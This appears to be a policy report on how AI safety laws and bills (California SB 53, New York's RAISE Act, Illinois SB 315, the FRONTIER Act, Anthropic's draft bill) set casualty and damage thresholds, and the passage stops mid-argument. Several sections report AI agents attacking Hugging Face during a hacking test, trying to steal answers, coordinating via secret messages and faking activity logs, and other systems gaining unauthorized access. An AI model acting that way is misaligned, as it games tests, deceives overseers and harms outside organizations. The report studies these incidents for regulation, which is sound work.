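Anyone who calls an impact "significant" has to judge how large it is, even if the definition gives no totals. Numbers at least make that judgment explicit. If one company rates a danger "moderate" and another rates the same danger "critical", the AI Office can't tell from the labels whether they disagree about the facts or only use the words differently.

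China's cybersecurity rules define severity in both words and numbers. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) lists severe threats to national security or social order in the top grade alongside the numerical examples. In the 2023 draft, an incident that exceeded one of the figures would "normally" fall in that grade, and a final clause covered other incidents of comparable gravity. A company whose incident exceeds one of the figures knows it must report, and officials can still treat a smaller incident as serious.

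The drawback is that a company below every figure can't be sure it falls outside the definition. That uncertainty matters little for a duty to report, because an unnecessary report takes some time but puts little other burden on the company. It would matter much more if the same definition determined when a government could fine a company or block a model's release.

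## 2026: The California formula spreads to New York, Illinois and Congress

American legislators who followed California in 2026 mostly adopted its thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York replaced its own casualty figure with California's, and Illinois enacted California's definition unchanged. Two federal proposals kept the figures but changed much of the definition's wording.

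### New York replaces its definition

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless California's law replaced its entire text. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Bores, then agreed on a compromise that took much of its wording from California's law but kept several New York provisions.

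The New York State Senate's amending text replaces "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk, nearly word for word. The lower casualty figure extends the law to harms with 51 to 99 casualties. Dropping the test for harm inflicted by an intervening person probably widens the law more, because on a strict reading that test would have excluded most terrorist attacks.

Other changes narrowed the definition. The 2025 version had no single-incident rule and covered almost any serious crime a model might commit on its own. The new list includes only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. If an unsupervised model deliberately burned down a $1.2 billion chip factory without hurting anyone, the fire would have met the 2025 definition because arson is a crime of intent. Under the amended law, it would count only if the model had evaded human control or started the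 fire through a cyberattack.

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban, so the threshold now mainly determines what a company must study and disclose. The amendment also cut maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

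New York kept a shorter deadline than California's 15 days for reporting critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or knowing enough to reasonably believe so. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. From 2028, the office may use its yearly report to recommend changes to any part of the law, including the severity thresholds, whereas California's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine coverage.

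Some descriptions of the law, including TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, still give the 2025 figure of 100 or more people. A developer relying on one of these descriptions could overlook a risk of 70 casualties, which the amended law covers.

### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois's SB 315 uses California's definition and exclusions. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly sets the property threshold at $1 billion. Some summaries wrongly give it as $1 million, perhaps because that is the act's maximum penalty for a first violation. With a $1 million threshold, the definition could cover a single ransomware attack on a medium-sized company.

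Accounts also differ on when Governor Pritzker signed the bill. Most give July 6, which fits the Daily Herald's report that he signed it on a Monday, but Latham & Watkins (2026) gives July 7.

The main addition is a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor that has no financial interest in the company and whose payment doesn't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

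The audit concerns compliance, so it may not settle disputes about how large a harm could be. If a company commits in its framework to test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the auditor can check that the company ran the test and acted on the result. The act does not require the auditor to forecast the death toll separately. A company that followed its own procedure and estimated 40 casualties might pass the audit even if the auditor would have estimated 60.

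Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as a sign that the states are settling on a common regulatory model.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* used California's figures but left out several of California's limits. The July 22 House text of the FRONTIER Act restored most of those limits and also covered a new kind of weapon.

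| | California SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's activity must materially contribute to the harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single-incident rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help with the same weapons that is not publicly available | The draft's test, with cyber weapons added |
| Falls in share value | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded |
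| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable without injury | Reportable without injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without injury | Reportable without injury |
| Failure of a model's safeguards | Not listed | Reportable | Not listed |
| Emergency orders against a model | No | No | Yes |

The single-incident rule matters most for many small crimes. If one model, acting without supervision, broke into 1,300 companies and destroyed $800,000 of property at each, the total would be $1.04 billion. The June draft would allow that total to count, but under the FRONTIER Act each break-in would probably be a separate incident, far below the threshold.

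The FRONTIER Act's reference to cyber weapons would cover many of the human-directed attacks that California's law leaves out. If a gang used a model to write a program that disabled hospital equipment and killed 60 patients, the bill would cover the attack, provided that the program was a "cyber weapon" and the model's help was not publicly available. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so lawyers could argue about whether ordinary ransomware is one. An attack that hurt nobody would still have to cause more than a billion dollars of property damage to be covered.

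The reporting rules would have covered the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face if the escaped OpenAI models were frontier models. Under the federal bill, loss of control is enough to require a report, and the developer would have had 72 hours to file it.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under both federal texts, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act applies this test to "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Each must hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate.

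The bill has no formula for the comparison. An assessor might estimate that a model would bring $40 billion in benefits but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling an epidemic that killed 10,000 people. The expected toll would be 10 deaths, or $100 million if the assessor valued each life at $10 million, and the model would pass easily. If the epidemic would instead kill 10 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, or $100 billion, and the model would fail.

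These invented numbers show a weakness in the test. Because it compares total benefits with total risk, the first model passes as the test is worded, even if a cheap filter could have halved the danger. Under SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, leaving out that filter would have been hard to defend. The benefits also go mostly to the company and its customers, while people who never use the model could die in the epidemic.

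If a model fails, the assessor recommends corrections, and the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The model does not automatically come off the market. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrections become mandatory.

### Imminent catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power depends on "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This requires the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending. A model that could help someone make a pathogen poses a risk today, even if an attack would take two years to prepare. Read literally, the definition would cover almost any existing catastrophic risk. A court might give "imminent" more weight, since the bill treats orders under this power as emergency measures.

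If an assessor finds that a model fails the benefit test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral. The Secretary's power covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

The process has two stages:

1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides that there isn't time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
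2. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.

An order could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to renew it. During the provisional stage, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the order. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who willfully violated an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

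The Secretary does not have to find that a model's risks outweigh its benefits. The Secretary could therefore issue an order against a model that had passed its assessor's test, if the remaining catastrophic risk was imminent. But the risk would also have to meet the severity threshold, so the Secretary could not use this power against a model likely to kill 40 people within a week.

The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use any other law that allowed them to act against a smaller danger, such as the threat to 40 people, without the hearings and deadlines that protect a developer accused of posing a larger one. Anthropic's draft bill, which became the center of a dispute in October, would give courts a comparable power.

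### What the federal bill would do to state laws

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would block state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It is unclear whether "new" would spare state obligations that predate the act's passage.

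The severity threshold also affects how much power the states would keep. The bill's restrictions on disclosure and audit laws refer to catastrophic risk, so a state could apparently still make developers publish their tests for dangers that threaten 20 people, but not 200. But the restriction on incident reporting covers safety incidents of any size. States could still pass child-protection laws and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers.

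Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face intrusion, wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena reported that the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. It had not become law by early December, and it is unclear how far it had moved in committee by then. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

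### Why legislators copied the formula

Supporters mostly argued for one set of rules. Representative Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", and Ripon Advance reported that the sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. OpenAI told Fortune it hoped the state laws would inform a national framework. Pritzker accused Congress and the president of failing to act and said states could work together instead.

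These reasons support using the same figures in every state, but they don't explain why the figures should be 50 people and a billion dollars. California's legislature left no record of why it chose them. Legislators in New York and Illinois found the figures acceptable enough to adopt, but that adds no evidence about which harms deserve attention.

Matching casualty figures also reduces developers' work less than the patchwork argument suggests. A company that looked for every risk of more than 50 casualties would also find every risk of 100 or more, so it could have met both California's figure and New York's old one with the same assessment. Differences in the conduct covered and in reporting rules create more work, and some remain. A developer has 15 days to report an incident in California but only 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

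Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, defended SB 315 as "the baseline of accountability we already expect from every other high-impact industry" (Illinois Senate Democrats). The comparison holds for disclosure in general but is weaker for the threshold, because the older rules on gas pipelines and chemical plants require a report after a single death.

Critics have mostly objected to how little the copied laws and bills require. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. New York and Illinois also copied drafting mistakes from California. They use its definition of a reportable loss of control, which has the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed, and they too leave "serious injury" and "single incident" undefined.

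### Bills that use the figures to limit liability

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), used a severity threshold to protect developers. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill on February 4, 2026. Its definition of critical harm was close to the one in New York's 2025 law: death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in property. The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

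A developer would not be liable for such harm if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for AI models or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

Under this bill, a larger disaster could leave victims with fewer rights. If a developer's carelessness contributed to an attack that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, their families could sue for negligence. If one more person died, all 100 families could lose that right. In court, the developer would therefore want a higher death count and the families a lower one, the reverse of their preferences under a reporting law. By contrast, an accident that meets the nuclear criteria is easier to sue over.

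OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

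The best argument for the bill is that it would give companies a reason to write and follow a safety protocol. But a disclosure law would give them the same reason and let victims keep their claims. Liability is a weak deterrent for losses larger than a company could ever pay, but this bill would remove liability starting at a billion dollars, which the largest developers could pay.

According to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told WIRED that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That usually happens when a bill misses a deadline. Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would instead increase developers' liability.

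Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which combined reporting on catastrophic risk with protections for children. Munis gives the bill's casualty threshold as 50 or more. The bill set no minimum for harm to children, so a developer could be liable if its model caused one child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

The FRONTIER Act contains a narrower liability shield, which protects assessors instead of developers. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialized in a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. If an assessor carelessly overlooked a danger and 60 people died, their families could not sue it, but if 30 people died, the families could argue that the shield did not apply because no catastrophic risk had materialized.

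## Harms that neither deaths nor dollars measure

SB 53 leaves out many of the harms that AI has already caused. Goodwin notes that the law concentrates on catastrophic risk instead of bias, misinformation or privacy. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that deepfakes, privacy violations and lost jobs had already had real-world effects. It called large-scale harm by malicious users and loss of human control "more speculative", but the law's definition of catastrophic risk mainly covers these dangers.

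The definition omits harms for different reasons, so no single change would cover them all. Lowering the casualty threshold to ten people, for example, would still leave out a manipulated election.

### Harms with no accepted unit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum over several months to see whether the comments could change people's minds. One chatbot claimed to be a Black man and criticized the Black Lives Matter movement. Forum members learned in 2025 that some of the people they had been arguing with were chatbots. The Assembly committee cited the experiment and warned that such manipulation at scale could undermine democratic institutions.

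A changed opinion is neither "the death of, or serious injury to" a person nor "damage to, or loss of, property", even if a political group uses AI to change many voters' opinions before a close election. Researchers might estimate, with a wide margin of error, that a campaign aimed at a million voters had changed 20,000 votes. But there is no accepted way to convert votes into casualties or dollars, and 20,000 votes could decide one election and make no difference to another.

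Surveillance and loss of privacy can be partly measured by counting the people whose records leaked, as China's rules do, but that count doesn't distinguish a leaked street address from a leaked psychiatric file. Surveillance can also make people afraid to speak, which is harder to measure because the harm consists of things they didn't say. Concentration of power is also hard to measure. The committee warned that those who control powerful AI systems may use them to suppress dissent. A company's market share is easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to political influence.

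### Harms spread over many events

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations in a given week that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed, but several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged relatives to kill themselves or helped them do it.

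SB 53 covers only harm "arising from a single incident." If courts found that a chatbot had contributed to 60 suicides in a year, the law would probably treat them as 60 incidents with one death each and exclude them. Removing that rule wouldn't be enough to include them, because the listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, and California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime.

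Theft is on the list, so only the single-incident rule excludes small frauds by an unsupervised model, however large their combined losses.

### Harms that build up slowly

Young workers may already be losing jobs to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to study employment among workers aged 22 to 25. They found that it had fallen by 13% since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Other economists have questioned how much of the decline is due to AI.

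The decline would fall outside the definition even if AI had caused all of it. It did not come from a single incident, a job that a company never advertised is hard to describe as lost property, and replacing workers is not among the conduct the definition lists. In May 2026, California Governor Newsom separately ordered state agencies to study layoffs, changes in hiring and skills gaps linked to AI, according to StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom signs executive order to prepare workforce for AI disruption*.

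### Warning signs without injury

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills and were apparently trying to steal the answers. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse inside a hospital or a power grid.

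Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires a report of a loss of control only if it is one "causing death or bodily injury", which excludes the attack.

The faked logs make this a closer case than Snow's answer suggests, because the rule on models that deceive their developers requires no injury. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a court might well find that the exception for tests of deception does not apply. The deception would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act gives no method for deciding whether it does.

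Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The reporting rules would probably also not cover a model that copied itself to an outside server and did nothing more, unless it had deceived its developer. Yet the legislature described incident reporting in SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, as a way to inform officials promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

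### Large losses from conduct that is not listed

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is one and a half times SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and the act defines property to include intangible property, which could cover copyrights.

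The downloads still fall outside the definition because the harm must involve "a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, and people at the company made the copies. The settlement also doesn't measure the authors' losses, since American copyright law allows damages far above what a victim actually lost.

Physical harm can also fall outside the list. The Assembly committee warned that when health care and finance depend on a few models, one flaw could cause failures across a whole sector. Such a flaw could kill hundreds of patients in a day without any model escaping control or doing anything that would be a crime.

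### Catastrophe by accumulation

Harms that seem too small or too slow to meet the definition might combine into a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible decline of humanity. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources people need to live. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a permanent collapse.

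Most writing on the subject has assumed that a catastrophe is one decisive event. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". SB 53's single-incident rule is similar but applies to much smaller harms.

The accumulative argument comes from systems analysis, the study of how effects spread between connected parts. Different AI systems at first disturb separate areas, such as the job market or political debate, but the disturbances spread and reinforce each other. For example, people who have lost their jobs may be more receptive to propaganda, and a divided legislature may then fail to help the unemployed. As this continues, institutions become less able to correct problems. Eventually, a shock they could once have absorbed overwhelms them.

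Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked video and text have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

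SB 53 could cover the cyberattack in this scenario if the model acted without meaningful supervision and the blackouts counted as one incident. It would cover almost none of the earlier harms, even though they would affect how many people the attack killed. Suppose a blackout would kill 20 people in a country with well-run hospitals and emergency broadcasts that people believe, but 400 in a country without them. The same attack would be below the threshold in the first country and far above it in the second. A careful developer would consider a country's fragility when forecasting the toll, so the single-incident rule does not completely exclude accumulated harm. But the developer would not have to consider how its own models were making society more fragile.

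One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. This only partly answers the objection, because global connections also helped countries share vaccines and recover. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the problem is complex but sees this as a reason to develop better monitoring. Kasirzadeh does not explain how to set the critical thresholds that such monitoring would need. The paper's scenario is also a thought experiment, so it shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen but not how likely one is.

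Dropping the single-incident rule would not solve the problem, because the damage in the scenario comes from many companies' models over many years, and any one developer could argue that its contribution was not material. Kasirzadeh instead proposes that a central authority oversee the most advanced models, while a network of other agencies monitors individual sectors and shares data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. SB 53 could then keep its single-incident rule, as long as other agencies were responsible for harms that accumulate.

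### The case for a narrow law

Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said on the AI policy podcast *Scaling Laws* in October 2025 that SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 is mainly a transparency law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly describes SB 53 as what the state's political process would accept.

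Politics explains some of the gaps, such as the late change that limited some reportable incidents to cases of actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. But we can't know whether Newsom would have rejected SB 53 with broader reporting rules.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law leaves room for experiment because it is based on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That description fits the incident reports fairly well, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers mostly hypothetical harms and excludes several that have already happened.

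A better argument is that developers need a definite task. A company can test whether its model helps a novice make a nerve agent, but there is no comparable test for whether a model will weaken democracy. This is a good reason to limit what developers must assess in advance, but a weaker reason to limit incident reports, because a company doesn't need to forecast anything to report a break-in it knows its model has committed. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But the legislature could require reports only when a model escapes control, which would leave out ordinary break-ins.

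### Which excluded harms other laws cover

Supporters of a narrow law can also argue that other laws deal with the harms it omits. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) claims that the state has laws on "nearly every major area of AI policy", including companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers.

| Excluded harm | Other law or government action | Main gap |
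|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Federal copyright law | Small for this harm: the authors recovered $1.5 billion |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | 2025 state law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for suicidal users | Covers companion chatbots, not every use of a model |
| Small frauds | Laws on theft and fraud, and a state measure against AI robocall scams | Mostly punishes scammers, who may be hard to find |
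| Election manipulation | 2019 state law on undisclosed bots and 2024 laws on deepfakes | A court struck down two of the 2024 laws |
| Loss of privacy and surveillance | State privacy law and a 2026 order on what AI the state buys | The order covers only the state's own purchases |
| Job losses | 2026 order to study the labor market | Requires research, not action by developers |
| Concentration of power | Antitrust law | Protects competition, not democracy |
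| A model's escape without injury | The attorney general can investigate, as he has with OpenAI | No duty to report it to the state |

Election laws show how partial this coverage can be. According to KQED, California passed three bills in 2024. The first let judges order people to take down deceptive election deepfakes or pay damages, the second required large platforms to remove or label them within 72 hours of a report, and the third required campaigns to disclose their use of AI in advertising. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first on free speech grounds and the second because it conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms.

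None of the three dealt with written arguments from chatbots like those on Reddit. The 2019 law bans bots that hide what they are in order to influence a vote or a sale, but the Zurich researchers were only trying to change opinions.

State purchasing rules address some of the harms that deaths and dollars don't measure. A March 2026 order on state purchases of AI (Governor of California, 2026) mentions free speech, voting, discrimination and surveillance. But it doesn't bind a company that sells a surveillance system to a buyer other than the state.

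The argument about other laws is therefore strongest for harms with an identifiable victim, who can often sue or complain under an older law, and weakest for an escape that hurts nobody or gradual changes that affect everyone a little.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that measures harm differently. The nonprofit, which had criticized SB 1047's $500 million figure, published it in July 2026. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that a company had been careless. An AI model would have to cause one of these:

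- at least 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would be debilitating to the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage over any 12 months

The bill counts deaths and injuries from a single event or from the combined operation of one developer's models over any 12-month period. It doesn't list which kinds of conduct qualify, so fatal medical advice could count as readily as help with a nerve agent.

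This definition is wider than SB 53's for scattered harms but narrower for many single disasters.

| Event | SB 53's severity threshold | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| One attack kills 60 people | Met | Not met |
| One attack kills 99 people and seriously injures 499 others | Met, with 598 casualties | Not met, unless it disrupts infrastructure or destroys enough property |
| One company's chatbots cause 110 separate suicides in a year | Probably not met | Met |
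| One company's chatbots cause 90 separate suicides every year | Probably not met | Not met |

The 12 months can start on any date, so if 60 people died in the second half of one year and 60 in the first half of the next, the bill would count all 120 together and the company would not avoid the threshold.

If separate deaths are added up to reach the act's threshold, the first victim's family would have no claim under the act until the hundredth death, which might come months later. The developer could then defeat every family's claim under the act by showing that its models had not caused a few of the deaths. The families would keep their rights under other laws, but those usually require them to prove negligence or a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, calls this an "impossible burden" when the company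 holds the evidence.

Yearly totals also work better for assigning liability than for assessing risk. A court can count the victims after a disaster, but a developer trying to assess the risk beforehand would have to forecast a year of harm from every use of all its models. A narrow law avoids requiring such open-ended work.

In addition to this bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) drafted a child-safety bill under which chatbots would have a crisis procedure to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and connect users to a helpline. A third model bill, the institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would hold companies to the product liability laws that already cover other goods. The institute says courts are unsure whether those laws apply to AI models. Under ordinary product liability, one injured person can sue even if no one else is hurt.

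### Other units and a clause for comparable harms

Legislators could also count the people a failure affects or the hours of service it interrupts, as China does for cybersecurity incidents. They could also combine the two in person-hours, as Seveso III does. These measures are quick to calculate, but they give every hour equal weight, even though an hour without power is more dangerous in a heat wave than on a mild day.

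A count of people would work less well for elections. Platforms might be able to report that 5 million people had seen posts from accounts secretly run by AI, but most of them might have ignored the posts. For concentration of power, there is no obvious event to count.

SB 1047's clause on harms of "comparable severity" didn't require a unit of measurement, but it left developers uncertain about what it covered. It might have covered an AI campaign that overturned an election, if a court accepted that this was a grave harm to public safety and security. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by naming examples, or by having the clause trigger only reporting duties and reserving the numerical thresholds for heavier duties.

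None of these units would register warning signs, since an escape that hurts nobody and interrupts nothing scores zero on all of them. Legislators can solve that by dropping the injury requirement, as the FRONTIER Act would for loss of control and theft of model weights. In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting in California and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Broader reporting could also give legislators some of the evidence they would need to decide which other harms to count.

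## October 2026: The dispute over fifty deaths or a billion dollars

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let a judge stop the release or use of a frontier model only if the model posed an imminent risk above California's severity threshold. Before then, few people outside the legislatures had argued about the threshold's figures of 50 people and a billion dollars. AI safety advocates, who usually side with Anthropic on regulation, attacked the draft for days after it was published.

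In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for mandatory testing of advanced models and for government power to block dangerous ones. Axios expected the essay to revive accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its own lead (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). An accompanying policy framework from Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. The company confirmed on the day of the leak that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

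### From an evaluator's finding to a blocking order

The draft's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), closely follows SB 53 and keeps its single-incident rule. Some press accounts loosened the definition. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) refers to "killing or injuring more than 50 people", omitting the requirement that the injuries be serious.

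A blocking order would come about in five steps:

1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically assesses a developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator if the fee does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
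3. The department decides whether to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It has to make its own case to the court, separate from the evaluator's.
4. A judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. If the judge agrees with the department, the order stops the model's release or use.

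Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72-hour reporting period starts when the assessment ends. An evaluator who notices a danger on the third day of a 30-day assessment could wait until day 33 to report it.

The bill's list of risks is shorter than California's. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the harm has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that helped a group make nerve gas for a railway station would pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Because the bill's list omits chemical weapons, the government apparently could not get a blocking order on that ground, however many people the gas might kill.

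### The same figures in a different role

The severity threshold in SB 53 mostly determines what a company must study and disclose, while the one in Anthropic's draft would determine when the government could stop a model. This difference changes who is harmed by uncertainty about how many deaths or how much damage a model would cause.

Suppose forecasts for an attack range from 30 to 90 casualties. Under SB 53, a cautious developer would include the risk in its assessment, since doing so would be a small burden. In court, the developer's lawyers would produce an expert who expected 40 casualties, while the Commerce Department's expert might expect 70. A judge who found them equally persuasive would normally rule against the government, because it is the side asking for the order.

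The threshold would still exclude fewer models than some headlines implied. The department would have to prove only a material risk that 51 people would be hurt. The figures would matter most for dangers with a limited toll and little for a contagious pathogen. For example, an AI agent that had escaped its developer might keep breaking into small hospitals, endangering about ten patients each time. Even if it were almost certain to kill someone that week, no judge could block the model under the draft if each break-in counted as a separate incident.

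### Objections to the figures

The simplest complaint was that the threshold looked callous. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people "isn't really a problem". Tech Times UK reported that critics accused AI companies of dictating acceptable body counts.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, regards the California figures as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He argues that opponents of a lower threshold used to win partly by imagining trivial events it might cover. Since the intrusion into Hugging Face, he argues, legislators have real events to consider, and the balance of power has changed.

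Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. He added that it would not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. But he said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

Citing California explains where the numbers came from, but it is a weak defense of using them here, because California's legislature chose them for a law with no power to block anything. Nobody had asked whether 50 casualties was the right threshold for letting a court stop a model.

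### "Imminent" and the burden on the government

Lowering the figure to five casualties would not have satisfied most critics, because the department would still have had to show that the danger was imminent. Novara Media reports that officials would also have had to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar".

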